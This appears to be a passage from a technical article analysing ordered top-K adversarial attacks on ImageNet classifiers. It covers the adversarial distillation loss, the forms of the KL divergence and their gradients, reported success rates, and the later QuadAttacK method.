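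Attacks very close to this existed before Zhang and Wu's. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) took a source image and a "guide" image and changed the source until its internal features, the numbers that one of the network's layers computes, resembled those of the guide. With φ for the layer's output, the attack is to

minimise ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(guide)‖², with no colour value changing by more than a fixed cap.

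The attack by Sabour and colleagues needs a target image and a choice of layer, where other attacks need a target label (*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, 2019). The network usually gives the changed image the target image's label anyway. Sabour and colleagues tested 100 random pairs of ImageNet photographs on CaffeNet, an early image classifier. They matched the features at the last layer before the class scores and changed each pixel value by at most 10 out of 255. CaffeNet gave the changed image the target image's label in 95% of cases and never the original image's label. On several other networks, the changed image got the target image's label in 97% to 100% of cases.

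In one variant, Sabour and colleagues matched the class scores (logits) of a CaffeNet fine-tuned on photographic styles. Matching the earlier layer often failed on this network, but matching the logits readily produced adversarial images. Two images with the same logits have the same softmax probabilities, so this variant is almost exactly the hard case, with the network under attack also supplying the target. They mention it only briefly, in a discussion of failures, and give no success rate.

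The target in such an attack doesn't have to come from a real image. *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) describes an attack of the same family in which the attacker can copy the features of a particular picture or specify any features they like. The optimisation is the same either way. Replacing Zhang and Wu's formula with a recorded output would likewise change only where the target numbers come from.

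Using a recorded output as the teacher would, however, take away most of the attacker's control. For the Weimaraner photograph, one of the networks that Paniagua and colleagues attacked ranks four more breeds of dog after the true label. For a photograph of a table lamp, a network would rank "table lamp" first and probably other furnishings or lights after it. No ordinary photograph is likely to produce table lamp, langur, wig, hip and piggy bank in that order. A recorded output can therefore serve for a top-1 attack, but for an ordered attack on arbitrary labels, the attacker has to write the distribution.

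Sabour and colleagues compared their images, which were made to match a real picture, with ones from an attack that only aimed at a wrong label. Their images had features close to those of real photographs in the guide's class, while the features from the label attack were not close to those of their nearest real neighbour. Adversarial distillation resembles the label attack in that it constrains only the final output, though Zhang and Wu didn't examine the internal features.

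A successful match also doesn't show that any knowledge was transferred. Sabour and colleagues repeated their attack on untrained networks with random weights. With the same cap of 10, the attack on the trained CaffeNet reduced the distance to the guide's features to 12% of its starting value on average. The distance also fell to 12% on a network with random weights chosen to be mutually perpendicular, and to 26% on one with ordinary random weights.

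Using a recorded output as the target would thus make the attack only partly like distillation. The target would contain something a trained network had learned, but the attack would still fit a single image to it, and no model would learn anything. In Zhang and Wu's version, the target doesn't come from a trained classifier either, so only the loss function and the use of soft targets justify the name.

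### Does word similarity help?

Only the similarity term uses outside knowledge, which comes from text rather than images. Zhang and Wu conclude in their 2019 version that this knowledge is useful for designing adversarial distributions.

A target distribution that gives lookalike labels slightly more probability than unrelated ones might be reachable with a smaller perturbation. The scores of lookalike labels tend to rise and fall together, so changing a picture until a network classifies it as a tabby cat will probably also raise the score for "tiger cat". A distribution that gives "tiger cat" the same near-zero probability as "school bus" works against this tendency. The soft labels in ordinary distillation contain information about which labels are similar, but a hand-written distribution needs another source for it.

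The experiments don't test this argument, however. Zhang and Wu ran only α = 1, citing the computation needed to test other values. Setting α to zero would remove the similarities and leave everything else unchanged, but neither version of the paper reports such a run. Paniagua and colleagues reran adversarial distillation as a baseline for their own attack, but they didn't make this comparison either. The attack's advantage over the extended Carlini-Wagner loss isn't enough to test the argument, because the two methods also differ in the loss and in every other feature of the distribution.

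Zhang and Wu tested adversarial distillation with the five labels most similar to the true label as targets, and then with the five least similar. On ResNet-50 with a budget of 9×30, it succeeded on 96.5% of images with the similar targets and on 77.1% with the dissimilar ones. Word similarity therefore helps to predict which targets are easy. Since α was 1 in both runs, the results don't show whether the similarity term in the distribution makes any target easier. The extended Carlini-Wagner attack, which uses no word vectors, also did worse on the dissimilar targets, and by a wider margin.

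The term is also weak at α = 1. Raising a label's average similarity from the lowest possible value to the highest adds 2 to its logit, but the fifth target's logit is always at least 7.8 higher than the label's. If all 995 labels off the list had an average similarity of 1, they would share only 3.9% of the probability, compared with 1.5% at an average of 0. Averaging over the targets weakens the term further. A label with a similarity of 0.8 to one target and 0.1 to the other four has an average of 0.24, which makes it 1.27 times as probable as a label with no similarity to any of them. I would be surprised if removing the term made much difference, but confirming that would require a run with α = 0.

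A larger α would make the similarities, and therefore the choice of word vectors, matter much more. At K = 5 the requirement on α allows any value below 8.8. With α = 8 and an average similarity of 0.3 for every label off the list, those labels would together receive 14% of the probability.

A label's name is also an imperfect guide to what its images look like. The fourth target in the example, "hip", is a rose's fruit in ImageNet, but in ordinary text the word mostly refers to a part of the body. ImageNet has two labels named "crane", one for the bird and one for the machine. GloVe has a single vector for the word, so the two labels get a similarity of 1. Many labels, such as "German short-haired pointer", consist of several words, and Zhang and Wu don't explain how they turned these into one vector.

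Paniagua and colleagues object to the design itself, because the attacker has to fix the distribution before the optimisation starts. This imposes an order on the labels outside the list, although their order doesn't affect whether the attack succeeds. Setting α to zero would not fully answer the objection, because the distribution would then require those labels to have equal probabilities, which the attack doesn't need either.

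In 2019 Zhang and Wu acknowledged that word similarity may be a poor match for the task. They found that targets the network had scored low on the clean image were harder to reach, and they suggested measuring similarity by how often a network confuses two labels in its training data. The similarities would then come from a classifier's own behaviour, as they do in the soft labels of ordinary distillation, but Zhang and Wu left this idea for future work.

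## Fitting the perturbation to the distribution

Once the attacker has written the target distribution P, the rest of adversarial distillation is the Carlini-Wagner search with a different loss. With p̂ for the probabilities that the network returns for the changed image, the problem is to

minimise ‖δ‖ + λ · KL(p̂‖P), with every number in x + δ between 0 and 1.

Zhang and Wu describe the search only briefly, but they say they built it on AdverTorch. Most of the missing details are in that toolkit's Carlini-Wagner attack, Royal Bank of Canada's *carlini_wagner.py* (2018). The file contains only the top-1 margin loss and ignores any other loss a user supplies, so Zhang and Wu must have written their own loss and success test. They report no other changes, and the description below assumes there were none.

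### The loop

For one image and one value of λ, the program goes through these steps:

1. It converts every colour value into the unbounded variable w with Carlini and Wagner's tanh formula and starts with no change to the image.
2. In a forward pass, the network computes 1,000 logits for the current image, and softmax turns them into p̂.
3. The program multiplies the KL divergence by λ and adds the squared ℓ2 norm of the perturbation.
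4. In a backward pass, it computes how this sum would change with each w. The network's weights enter the calculation but stay fixed.
5. If the current image meets the attack's goal with a smaller perturbation than any earlier success, the program saves it.
6. Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts the step for each variable to its recent gradients, updates w, and the program returns to step 2.

After 30 or 1,000 rounds, the program picks a new λ and starts again from the clean image. The first λ is 0.001, and each failure multiplies it by ten until an attempt succeeds. After that, the program tries the midpoint between the largest λ that failed and the smallest that succeeded. If the attack first succeeds at λ = 10, the nine values might be 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10, 5.5, 3.25, 4.375 and 3.8125. If all nine tries fail, the program returns the clean image.

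The program returns the smallest successful perturbation from any step of any try. This often isn't the last one it computed, and its KL divergence may still be well above zero.

The tanh conversion keeps every colour value in range, but it also affects which pixels the attack changes. A small change in w changes a colour value x by 2x(1 − x) times as much. This factor is 0.5 for a mid-grey value and 0.02 for a value of 0.01. It would be zero for pure black or white, so the toolkit first shifts these values very slightly inwards. Their factor is then about one millionth, so the attack hardly changes them.

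Adam's first step moves each w by about the learning rate, almost regardless of the gradient's size. At the toolkit's default of 0.01, every value in a mid-grey image changes by 0.005, which gives an ℓ2 norm of about 1.9. That is nearly four times the average final norm of the top-1 Carlini-Wagner attack at 9×1000. The optimiser may therefore spend much of a 30-step run shrinking a perturbation it initially made too large. Zhang and Wu don't state their learning rate.

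Paniagua and colleagues noticed a similar problem when they reran the method. The perturbation grew quickly in the first steps, and the optimiser's momentum then made it hard to shrink. They added about five warm-up steps and then reset the optimiser's state, which they report significantly improved every attack they compared. Their version also starts from faint random noise, clips colour values to the allowed range instead of using tanh, and takes larger steps for longer target lists on some networks. In single-try runs, it fixes λ at 5 for one target and 10 for five or more. Their results for adversarial distillation therefore come from a somewhat different version of the method than Zhang and Wu's, even at the same budget.

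### From logits to pixels

The loss affects the image only through the logits. Let g(j) be the derivative of the loss with respect to the logit of label j. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image is then

g(1) · ∇z(1) + g(2) · ∇z(2) + … + g(1000) · ∇z(1000),

where ∇z(j) lists how much each colour value affects logit j. One backward pass computes the whole sum without working out the 1,000 lists separately. The lists depend on the network and the current image but not on the loss, so two losses differ only in the weights g(j). A positive g(j) makes the optimiser lower that logit and a negative one makes it raise the logit.

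### The two orders of the KL divergence

Zhang and Wu's 2019 paper and the 2020 revision both give the loss as KL(p̂‖P), with the network's prediction first, and describe ordinary distillation as using the KL divergence in the same way. But ordinary distillation puts the teacher's distribution first. Since P is the teacher's distribution here, the matching loss would be KL(P‖p̂), which produces different gradients.

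For softmax, the derivative of p̂(c) with respect to z(j) is p̂(c) · (1 − p̂(j)) if c = j and −p̂(c) · p̂(j) otherwise. The derivative of the printed loss with respect to p̂(c) is ln(p̂(c)/P(c)) + 1. Multiplying the two and adding up over all c gives

g(j) = p̂(j) · [ln(p̂(j)/P(j)) + 1] − p̂(j) · Σ p̂(c) · [ln(p̂(c)/P(c)) + 1].

The sum on the right is KL(p̂‖P) + 1, because the probabilities add up to 1. The two ones cancel, and the printed form has the gradient

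g(j) = p̂(j) · [ln(p̂(j)/P(j)) − KL(p̂‖P)].

In the usual form, only −Σ P(c) · ln p̂(c) depends on the image. The derivative of ln p̂(c) with respect to z(j) is 1 − p̂(j) if c = j and −p̂(j) otherwise, so everything collapses to

g(j) = p̂(j) − P(j).

Suppose there are three labels, the true one and two targets, with P = (0.02, 0.55, 0.43), and the clean image gives p̂ = (0.98, 0.01, 0.01). In the printed form, the logarithms are ln 49 = 3.892, −ln 55 = −4.007 and −ln 43 = −3.761, so the divergence is 0.98 · 3.892 − 0.040 − 0.038 = 3.736. The gradient for the true label is then 0.98 · (3.892 − 3.736) = 0.152, and those for the targets are −0.077 and −0.075. The usual form gives gradients of 0.96, −0.54 and −0.42. Its divergence is 3.744, almost the same as the printed form's here, but the printed form's gradient is only about a sixth as large.

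The next table repeats the calculation for a more confident and a less confident prediction.

| p̂ | Printed loss | Gradient of printed loss | Usual loss | Gradient of usual loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.9998, 0.0001, 0.0001) | 3.91 | (0.0025, −0.0013, −0.0012) | 8.26 | (0.98, −0.55, −0.43) |
| (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 3.74 | (0.152, −0.077, −0.075) | 3.74 | (0.96, −0.54, −0.42) |
| (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) | 1.69 | (1.03, −0.54, −0.49) | 0.82 | (0.58, −0.35, −0.23) |

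The printed form gives a weak gradient when the network is confident because it multiplies each label's term by that label's current probability. A target label with a probability of 0.0001 contributes almost nothing, however far it is below its target value. The true label's term also vanishes. The divergence is an average of the logarithms weighted by p̂, so when the true label has nearly all the probability, the average nearly equals that label's own logarithm and the difference in the bracket is close to zero. The printed loss therefore levels off at ln(1/0.02), or 3.91, as the network approaches full confidence in the true label, while the usual loss keeps rising.

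This also matters later in an ordered attack. Suppose the first target has reached 0.9998, while the second target and the true label are still tied at 0.0001 each. The second target's gradient is −0.43 in the usual form but only −0.0009 in the printed one.

A larger λ can compensate for a weak signal, but it scales the signal by the same factor throughout a try. The squared norm has a gradient of 2δ, which pulls the image back toward the clean one. This pull is zero at the start and grows with the perturbation. If λ times the loss gradient is small, the two gradients balance while the image is still close to the clean one, and the attack gets stuck. A λ large enough to start the attack is far too large later, because the true label's gradient in the printed form grows about 400-fold between the first and last rows of the table. Carlini and Wagner found the same difficulty with losses computed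 from probabilities. In the usual form, the true label's gradient falls by less than half between the same two rows.

### Which labels the signal reaches

With 1,000 labels, the order of the two distributions also affects which logits the attack raises. An example is the Weimaraner photograph with its five targets, from table lamp to piggy bank, and all word similarities set to zero. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the network gives "Weimaraner" a probability of 0.98 and spreads the rest evenly over the other 999 labels, although real networks spread it much less evenly.

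| | KL, printed form | KL, usual form | Extended Carlini-Wagner loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weimaraner (true label) | 0.213 | 0.980 | 5 |
| The five targets together | −0.002 | −0.985 | −5 |
| The other 994 labels together | −0.211 | 0.005 | 0 |

In the usual form, nearly all of the upward push goes to the targets, in proportion to the probabilities the attacker assigned them. In the printed form, the targets receive less than 1% of it, because each target gets only about twice as much as each of the 994 labels off the list. The printed form therefore works almost like an untargeted attack at the start. Changing λ cannot correct this, because λ scales all the weights equally.

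The extended Carlini-Wagner loss (CW^K) also acts on the right labels. Each of its five terms compares one target with the true label, which is the strongest label outside every set of targets. The true label's logit therefore gets a weight of +5, and the targets' weights sum to −5. The 2019 formula divides the −5 equally among the targets, but the 2020 formula doesn't always. These weights don't depend on the network's confidence. If the true label's probability rises from 0.98 to 0.9998 because its logit has grown, the loss increases but its gradient stays the same.

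However, CW^K can change direction abruptly, because a term's gradient switches from one logit to another as soon as a different label becomes the strongest rival or the weakest target. The usual KL form adjusts the weights on all 1,000 logits gradually as the probabilities change, and it starts to lower a new rival's logit once that label's probability exceeds its value in P.

### Which order the program used

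It is unclear from the published papers which form of the loss Zhang and Wu's program minimised. A later formula by Paniagua, Wu and colleagues is evidence for the printed form, because it writes the loss out term by term and weights each logarithm by the predicted probability. A simple swap of the two symbols in the original papers would not explain this, although the later formula could have repeated an earlier mistake.

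The success rates are evidence to the contrary. With only 30 steps per try, adversarial distillation succeeded on most of the ResNet-50 images even with the least similar targets. That would be surprising if the loss began by raising hundreds of unrelated labels along with the targets. This isn't proof, because Adam rescales the gradients and a network's logits don't move independently. Running the attack with each form of the loss would show how much the order matters.

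PyTorch, the library that AdverTorch uses, may add to the confusion. Its built-in KL function takes the prediction as its first argument and the target as its second, but computes KL(target‖prediction), so a line of code that looks like the printed formula can minimise the usual form instead. AdverTorch's Carlini-Wagner file contains no KL loss, so it doesn't show which order was used. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations* (Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu, 2025) lists a code repository for ordered top-K attacks, which is the natural place to check. Until someone does, the order that produced the reported results remains unknown.

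Zhang and Wu suggest trying other distances, including the Jensen-Shannon divergence and the earth mover's distance. The Jensen-Shannon divergence averages the KL divergences of both distributions from their midpoint, so their order doesn't matter. The earth mover's distance measures how much probability has to move between labels, and how far, so the attacker would have to define a distance between labels. Neither of their papers tests these alternatives.

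### Near and beyond the required order

CW^K and the KL losses also behave differently once the ranking is right. In the three-label example, p̂ = (0.30, 0.36, 0.34) already ranks the two targets first and second, so CW^K is zero and the optimiser only shrinks the perturbation. If it shrinks the perturbation so far that the order breaks, CW^K becomes positive and the optimiser raises the targets again. The search therefore tends to stay near the point where the order barely holds.

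The usual KL form still has a gradient of (0.28, −0.19, −0.09) at that point. It continues to lower the true label's score and raise those of both targets, which can protect the order against small changes to the image. But the attack doesn't need this extra lead, which usually takes a larger perturbation. Paniagua and colleagues later gave this as a reason to abandon such losses. The loop saves an image as soon as it succeeds, so the attacker can keep a small perturbation even if later steps produce larger ones.

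The KL losses give a weaker signal than CW^K just before the targets reach the right order. If p̂ = (0.02, 0.48, 0.50), the two targets are in the wrong order, but the distribution is already close to P, so both KL forms give these two labels gradients of only about −0.07 and +0.07. CW^K gives them gradients of −1 and +1 until the first target's probability reaches the second's.

Long lists make this weakness worse. With 20 targets, the recipe gives the last target about one three-hundredth of the first target's probability. When both start near zero, the usual form pushes the last target's logit up about one three-hundredth as hard as the first's. The 2019 version of CW^K pushes all 20 equally as long as the true label leads. But CW^K also largely fails with 20 targets, so the weak push on the last targets can't be the whole explanation.

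## What the first experiments found

Zhang and Wu ran adversarial distillation and the extended Carlini-Wagner attack (CW^K) with the same search, so the comparison is mostly between their losses. Their 2019 paper covers lists of one and five targets on two networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. The 2020 version adds lists of two and ten targets and a third network, AOGNet-12M, whose design Wu had published with other colleagues in 2019. All three networks were trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs, with no defence against attacks.

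For the test images, Zhang and Wu took the ImageNet validation images that all three networks classify correctly, drew 500 of the 1,000 categories at random, and picked two images from each. The filter keeps out free successes. Carlini and Wagner point out that if a classifier is right only 80% of the time, the easiest attack needs no change at all for the other 20% of images. (The 2019 paper requires only ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 to be right. The results that the two versions share are identical, so one of the two descriptions is probably inexact.)

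Every attack ran at budgets of 9×30 and 9×1000, and the attacks with ten targets also ran at 9×100.

### Best, average and worst cases

The best and worst cases are again meant to be the easiest and hardest targets, but Zhang and Wu can't have tried every ordered list of five or ten labels. They probably tried five random lists for each of the 1,000 images. Each success in those 5,000 attempts would add 0.02 percentage points to the average, and every average success rate in the 2020 tables is a multiple of 0.02. Paniagua and colleagues also drew five lists per image when they reran the method in 2023.

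An image counts as a success in the best case if any of its five lists works, and in the worst case only if all five do. Paniagua and colleagues state this rule in their 2025 paper, and Zhang and Wu's numbers fit it. For example, with ten targets and a 9×30 budget on ResNet-50, the average is 0.16%, exactly a fifth of the best case of 0.8%, so each of the eight successful images must have succeeded with only one list. The "worst case" in these tables is therefore the hardest of five random lists, which is much easier than the hardest possible list.

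### Results on ResNet-50

The table gives the average case. The ℓ2 norms are averages over successful attempts.

| Targets | Budget | CW^K success (%) | Distillation success (%) | CW^K ℓ2 | Distillation ℓ2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9×30 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 1.273 | 0.696 |
| 1 | 9×1000 | 100 | 100 | 0.516 | 0.472 |
| 2 | 9×30 | 99.4 | 99.5 | 4.95 | 1.94 |
| 2 | 9×1000 | 100 | 100 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
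| 5 | 9×30 | 29.3 | 80.7 | 7.94 | 5.13 |
| 5 | 9×1000 | 100 | 100 | 2.16 | 1.35 |
| 10 | 9×30 | 0 | 0.16 | – | 8.18 |
| 10 | 9×100 | 11.8 | 51.2 | 7.82 | 6.14 |
| 10 | 9×1000 | 64.5 | 98.4 | 5.99 | 3.45 |

With one or two targets, both attacks almost always succeed, but their perturbations differ in size. At 9×1000, adversarial distillation's average ℓ2 norm is smaller than the other attack's by 9% for one target, 23% for two and 37% for five. With five targets, the success rates differ only at the short budget, where they are 80.7% and 29.3%, a gap far too large to be chance with 1,000 images. With ten targets, the success rates still differ at 9×1000.

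Average norms are hard to compare when success rates differ, because each average covers a different set of attempts. With ten targets at 9×1000, adversarial distillation's average includes many attempts on which CW^K failed. Those attempts were probably harder, and harder attempts tend to need larger perturbations, so the figures of 3.45 and 5.99 may understate adversarial distillation's advantage.

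Some images are harder to attack than others, whichever target list is used. With five targets at 9×30, the attack failed on all five lists for 3.9% of images. If each attempt had an independent 80.7% chance of success, that figure would be about 0.03%.

Longer target lists also require larger changes to the image, though these are not necessarily visible. At 9×1000, adversarial distillation's largest change to any colour value averages 0.023 for one target, 0.043 for five and 0.081 for ten, or about 6, 11 and 21 of the 255 steps. The common cap of 8/255 would therefore rule out the typical five-target or ten-target result. The largest changes are this big partly because the search penalises only the ℓ2 norm, which can stay low despite a few large changes if most are small. Zhang and Wu left versions that penalise the ℓ1 or ℓ∞ norm for future work.

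For one target, Zhang and Wu also ran targeted versions of FGSM, PGD and MI-FGSM, with changes of up to 0.063, or 16 steps. FGSM had fooled ResNet-50 on 80.7% of images when any wrong answer counted, but it produced the chosen answer in only 0.46% of attempts. PGD reached 88.1% and MI-FGSM 99.98%.

### The 362.3% improvement

The 2020 paper highlights a 362.3% relative improvement in success rate. This figure comes from the worst case with ten targets at 9×1000 on ResNet-50, where CW^K succeeded on 20.4% of images and adversarial distillation on 94.3%, a difference of 73.9 percentage points (73.9 / 20.4 = 3.62).

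The gap is wider in the worst case because all five lists have to work. If attempts were independent, CW^K's average success rate of 64.5% would give a worst-case rate of 0.645⁵, or 11%, and adversarial distillation's average of 98.4% would give 92%. The real worst-case rates are somewhat higher because failures cluster on difficult images, but the gap is still wider than in the average case, where the relative improvement is 52.6%. In the best case, CW^K succeeds on 97.7% of images and adversarial distillation on 99.8%, a relative gain of 2.1% (the published table gives 3.0%, apparently an error).

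### The other two networks

| Network | Targets | Budget | CW^K success (%) | Distillation success (%) | CW^K ℓ2 | Distillation ℓ2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DenseNet-121 | 5 | 9×30 | 73.7 | 92.7 | 7.65 | 3.57 |
| DenseNet-121 | 5 | 9×1000 | 100 | 100 | 1.89 | 1.29 |
| DenseNet-121 | 10 | 9×100 | 12.4 | 61.4 | 7.83 | 7.71 |
| DenseNet-121 | 10 | 9×1000 | 97.2 | 100 | 5.67 | 3.19 |
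| AOGNet-12M | 5 | 9×30 | 10.8 | 46.3 | 6.41 | 5.28 |
| AOGNet-12M | 5 | 9×1000 | 100 | 100 | 1.73 | 1.01 |
| AOGNet-12M | 10 | 9×100 | 12.6 | 11.6 | 7.57 | 6.56 |
| AOGNet-12M | 10 | 9×1000 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 4.93 | 3.43 |

The results on DenseNet-121 are similar to those on ResNet-50, except that CW^K nearly matches adversarial distillation's success rate with ten targets at 9×1000. On AOGNet-12M, adversarial distillation loses its advantage in success rate with ten targets. At 9×1000, it failed in 8 of the 5,000 attempts and CW^K in 3, and at 9×100 CW^K was slightly ahead. Adversarial distillation's perturbations are still about 30% smaller at 9×1000. Zhang and Wu acknowledge that the improvement on this network is smaller, especially with ten targets, but don't explain why.

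With ten targets at the longest budget, adversarial distillation succeeds at least 98.4% of the time on every network, while CW^K ranges from 64.5% to 99.9%. The large gap on ResNet-50 thus comes from CW^K performing unusually poorly on that network, and is unlikely to be as large on others.

The success rate at 9×30 mainly measures how quickly the search finds a solution, not how small a change can fool the network. With five targets, adversarial distillation had its lowest success rate at 9×30 on AOGNet-12M (46.3%), yet at 9×1000 it needed smaller perturbations there than on the other two networks.

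### Where both attacks fail

With ten targets at 9×30, both attacks almost always failed on all three networks. In 5,000 attempts per network, adversarial distillation succeeded 8 times on ResNet-50, 13 times on DenseNet-121 and never on AOGNet-12M, while CW^K never succeeded on any of them. The obvious cause on ResNet-50 is too few steps, since increasing the steps per try from 30 to 100 raised adversarial distillation's success rate to 51.2%.

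Both attacks largely fail with 20 or more targets, even at 9×1000, but Zhang and Wu give no success rates for these cases. They also report no tests between 10 and 20 targets, so the paper doesn't show whether success falls gradually or suddenly. The published experiments stop at 1,000 steps, so they don't show whether more would help, though the ten-target results on ResNet-50 were still improving quickly between 100 and 1,000 steps, especially for CW^K.

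Zhang and Wu ask whether different attacks would do equally well with unlimited computation. The results for one and two targets partly suggest that they would. On ResNet-50, the difference in ℓ2 norm shrinks from 45% to 9% for one target and from 61% to 23% for two as the budget rises from 9×30 to 9×1000. With five targets, the difference is still 37% at the larger budget, and longer runs would be needed to find out whether it would disappear.

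The short-budget figures also depend on how the optimiser is set up. The 2023 rerun by Paniagua and colleagues added warm-up steps and made other changes to the search. For five targets at 9×30 on ResNet-50, adversarial distillation succeeded 95.0% of the time and CW^K 42.2%. Both rates are well above the original figures, but the gap between them is about as wide.

### Which targets are hard

Random lists don't show the large differences between targets. Zhang and Wu also tested the five labels whose names were most similar to the true label's and the five whose names were least similar, as well as the five wrong labels that ResNet-50 scored highest for the clean image and the five it scored lowest. The table also includes the random lists from the main experiment.

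| Targets | CW^K success, 9×30 (%) | Distillation success, 9×30 (%) | CW^K ℓ2, 9×1000 | Distillation ℓ2, 9×1000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest scores | 93.0 | 99.9 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Most similar names | 80.0 | 96.5 | 1.43 | 1.05 |
| Random | 29.3 | 80.7 | 2.16 | 1.35 |
| Least similar names | 27.1 | 77.1 | 2.15 | 1.39 |
| Lowest scores | 13.4 | 68.6 | 2.25 | 1.47 |

At 9×1000, every attack in the table succeeds on every image, so only the perturbation sizes differ.

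Zhang and Wu conclude that targets far from the true label are harder, by either measure. However, lists of the least similar names are barely harder than random lists, while lists of the most similar names are much easier. The pattern is even clearer on DenseNet-121, where success rates at 9×30 are 98.4% for the most similar names, 92.8% for the least similar and 92.7% for random ones. This would be expected if most of the 999 wrong labels have little to do with the photograph, since a random list would then consist mostly of distant labels.

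The network's own scores separate easy targets from hard ones better than names do. Part of that difference may come from the order of the list, which Zhang and Wu don't specify for this test. If the five highest-scored wrong labels had to appear in their existing order, the attack only needed to push the true label from first place to sixth or lower. With the five lowest-scored labels, it had to raise all five above nearly a thousand others.

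With one target, name similarity matters much less. In the 2019 paper, adversarial distillation at 9×1000 on ResNet-50 needed an average ℓ2 norm of 0.46 for the five labels with the most similar names, each attacked separately, and 0.49 for the five with the least similar. The order reverses in the worst case, where the hardest of the five labels needed 0.65 among similar names and 0.59 among dissimilar ones. DenseNet-121 shows the same reversal.

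### The 2025 test of low-scored targets

A later experiment seems to contradict the result for low scores. In 2025, Paniagua and colleagues tested the newer ordered attack RisingAttacK and their earlier QuadAttacK, using the K lowest-scored labels of each image as targets. For both attacks, these targets were no harder than random ones, a result they describe as counterintuitive.

Their figures are more mixed than that. The next table gives RisingAttacK's results with 60 optimisation steps for the study's shortest and longest lists of more than one target. ViT-B and DEiT-B are vision transformers, a different family of networks from the three that Zhang and Wu attacked. The published tables seem to have the ℓ1 and ℓ2 headings swapped, since the ℓ1 norm of a perturbation can never be smaller than its ℓ2 norm, so the table here swaps them back.

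| Network | Targets | Random: success (%) | Lowest: success (%) | Random: ℓ2 | Lowest: ℓ2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 5 | 95.6 | 92.9 | 1.15 | 1.38 |
| DenseNet-121 | 5 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 1.22 | 1.44 |
| ViT-B | 5 | 57.1 | 54.6 | 1.17 | 1.18 |
| DEiT-B | 5 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 1.06 | 1.01 |
| ResNet-50 | 30 | 66.4 | 53.4 | 7.03 | 5.94 |
| DenseNet-121 | 30 | 40.7 | 85.2 | 14.73 | 10.26 |
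| ViT-B | 30 | 95.3 | 99.8 | 9.73 | 6.95 |
| DEiT-B | 30 | 51.5 | 98.5 | 9.44 | 6.55 |

On ResNet-50 with five targets, the setting Zhang and Wu tested, the low-scored labels are again somewhat harder than random ones. RisingAttacK succeeds slightly less often on them and needs a 19% larger perturbation, compared with 9% larger for adversarial distillation at 9×1000 in Zhang and Wu's experiment. On this network, RisingAttacK with 60 steps also does worse on the low-scored labels at every tested list length from 5 to 30. The clear evidence for the 2025 claim comes from long lists on the other three networks, where the lowest-scored labels are easier than random ones, sometimes by a wide margin.

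The comparison also changed. Zhang and Wu compared the labels with the lowest scores to those with the highest, and the gap was large (68.6% against 99.9%). Paniagua and colleagues compared the lowest-scoring labels to random ones, which are already far from the top, ranking around 500th on average for the clean image. That gap is much smaller even in Zhang and Wu's data (68.6% against 80.7%).

Several other details differ. Paniagua and colleagues used the same five random lists for all 1,000 images, replacing a target only when it was the image's true label, so a single difficult list affects a fifth of their random attempts. Their low-scored lists are specific to each image and network, and the attack has to put the lowest-scored label first. They also took their networks from a different software collection, so their ResNet-50 may not have the same weights as Zhang and Wu's.

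None of this explains why long lists of low-scored labels should be easier targets than long random ones. The labels a network scores lowest for a given photograph may resemble each other. For a picture of a bird, they might mostly be household objects, whose scores tend to rise together. A random list of 30 mixes dogs, tools, fruit and vehicles, and the attack has to raise all their scores at once. As the list grows from five targets to 30, the targets' similarity to each other would then come to matter more than their distance from the starting image. An experiment could test this by comparing lists of related and unrelated labels that have equally low scores on the clean image.

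## QuadAttacK: solving for the order in feature space

With 20 targets, adversarial distillation and the extended Carlini-Wagner attack (CW^K) both largely fail, even with 9,000 steps per image. In 2023, Paniagua and colleagues argued that hand-written losses limit these attacks. Their attack, QuadAttacK, computes at every step how the network's internal features would have to change to produce the right order. It then changes the image to bring its features closer to those target features.

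### Two objections to the older attacks

One objection to hand-written losses is that they require more than the order. This is true of adversarial distillation, which prescribes a probability for every label even though any lead for the targets would be enough. The CW^K loss requires only the order, since it is zero as soon as the order holds, but during optimization it does nothing to protect targets that are already in the right order.

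The other objection is to measuring changes only in pixels. The ℓ2 norm treats all 150,528 colour values alike, although the network reacts strongly to some patterns of change and barely to others. A classifier's last layer takes a much shorter list of numbers, the feature vector, and training has arranged images by content in this feature space. Paniagua and colleagues therefore look for the smallest change to the features first. QuadAttacK keeps the pixel norm as a penalty because the attacker still wants a change that people won't notice.

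### Whether CW^K breaks a correct order

Paniagua and colleagues give an example with five labels, where the target order is 2, 3, 1 and the current ranking is 4, 2, 3, 5, 1. They worry that the next step could produce 1, 3, 2, 4, 5.

To test this, we can give labels 1 to 5 the logits 1, 4, 3, 5 and 2. Label 4 is the strongest rival in all three terms of CW^K, so the loss is (5 − 4) + (5 − 3) + (5 − 1) = 7. Its gradient is +3 for label 4, −1 for each target and 0 for label 5. If the optimiser could change the logits directly, it would raise all three targets by the same amount without changing their order, and a single step of size 1.1 would complete the attack.

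The optimiser changes pixels, however, and the network turns that change into new logits. How far each logit moves depends on how strongly the pixels affect it and on how much its pixel gradient overlaps with the others. Suppose the five pixel gradients are perpendicular and those of labels 1 to 4 have lengths 3, 1, 2 and 1. Each logit then moves in proportion to the square of its gradient's length, so the logit of label 1 rises nine times as fast as that of label 2, and the logit of label 3 rises four times as fast as that of label 2.

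| | Label 1 | Label 2 | Label 3 | Label 4 | Label 5 | Ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4, 2, 3, 5, 1 |
| One step of 1.1 on the logits | 2.1 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 1.7 | 2 | 2, 3, 1, 5, 4 |
| One step of 0.5 on the pixels | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5 | 3.5 | 2 | 1, 3, 2, 4, 5 |
| Seven steps of 0.05 on the pixels | 4.15 | 4.25 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 2 | 2, 3, 1, 4, 5 |

The single pixel step of 0.5 produces the ranking that Paniagua and colleagues warn about. With steps of 0.05, the same loss and network reach the required order, and the three targets never change places throughout.

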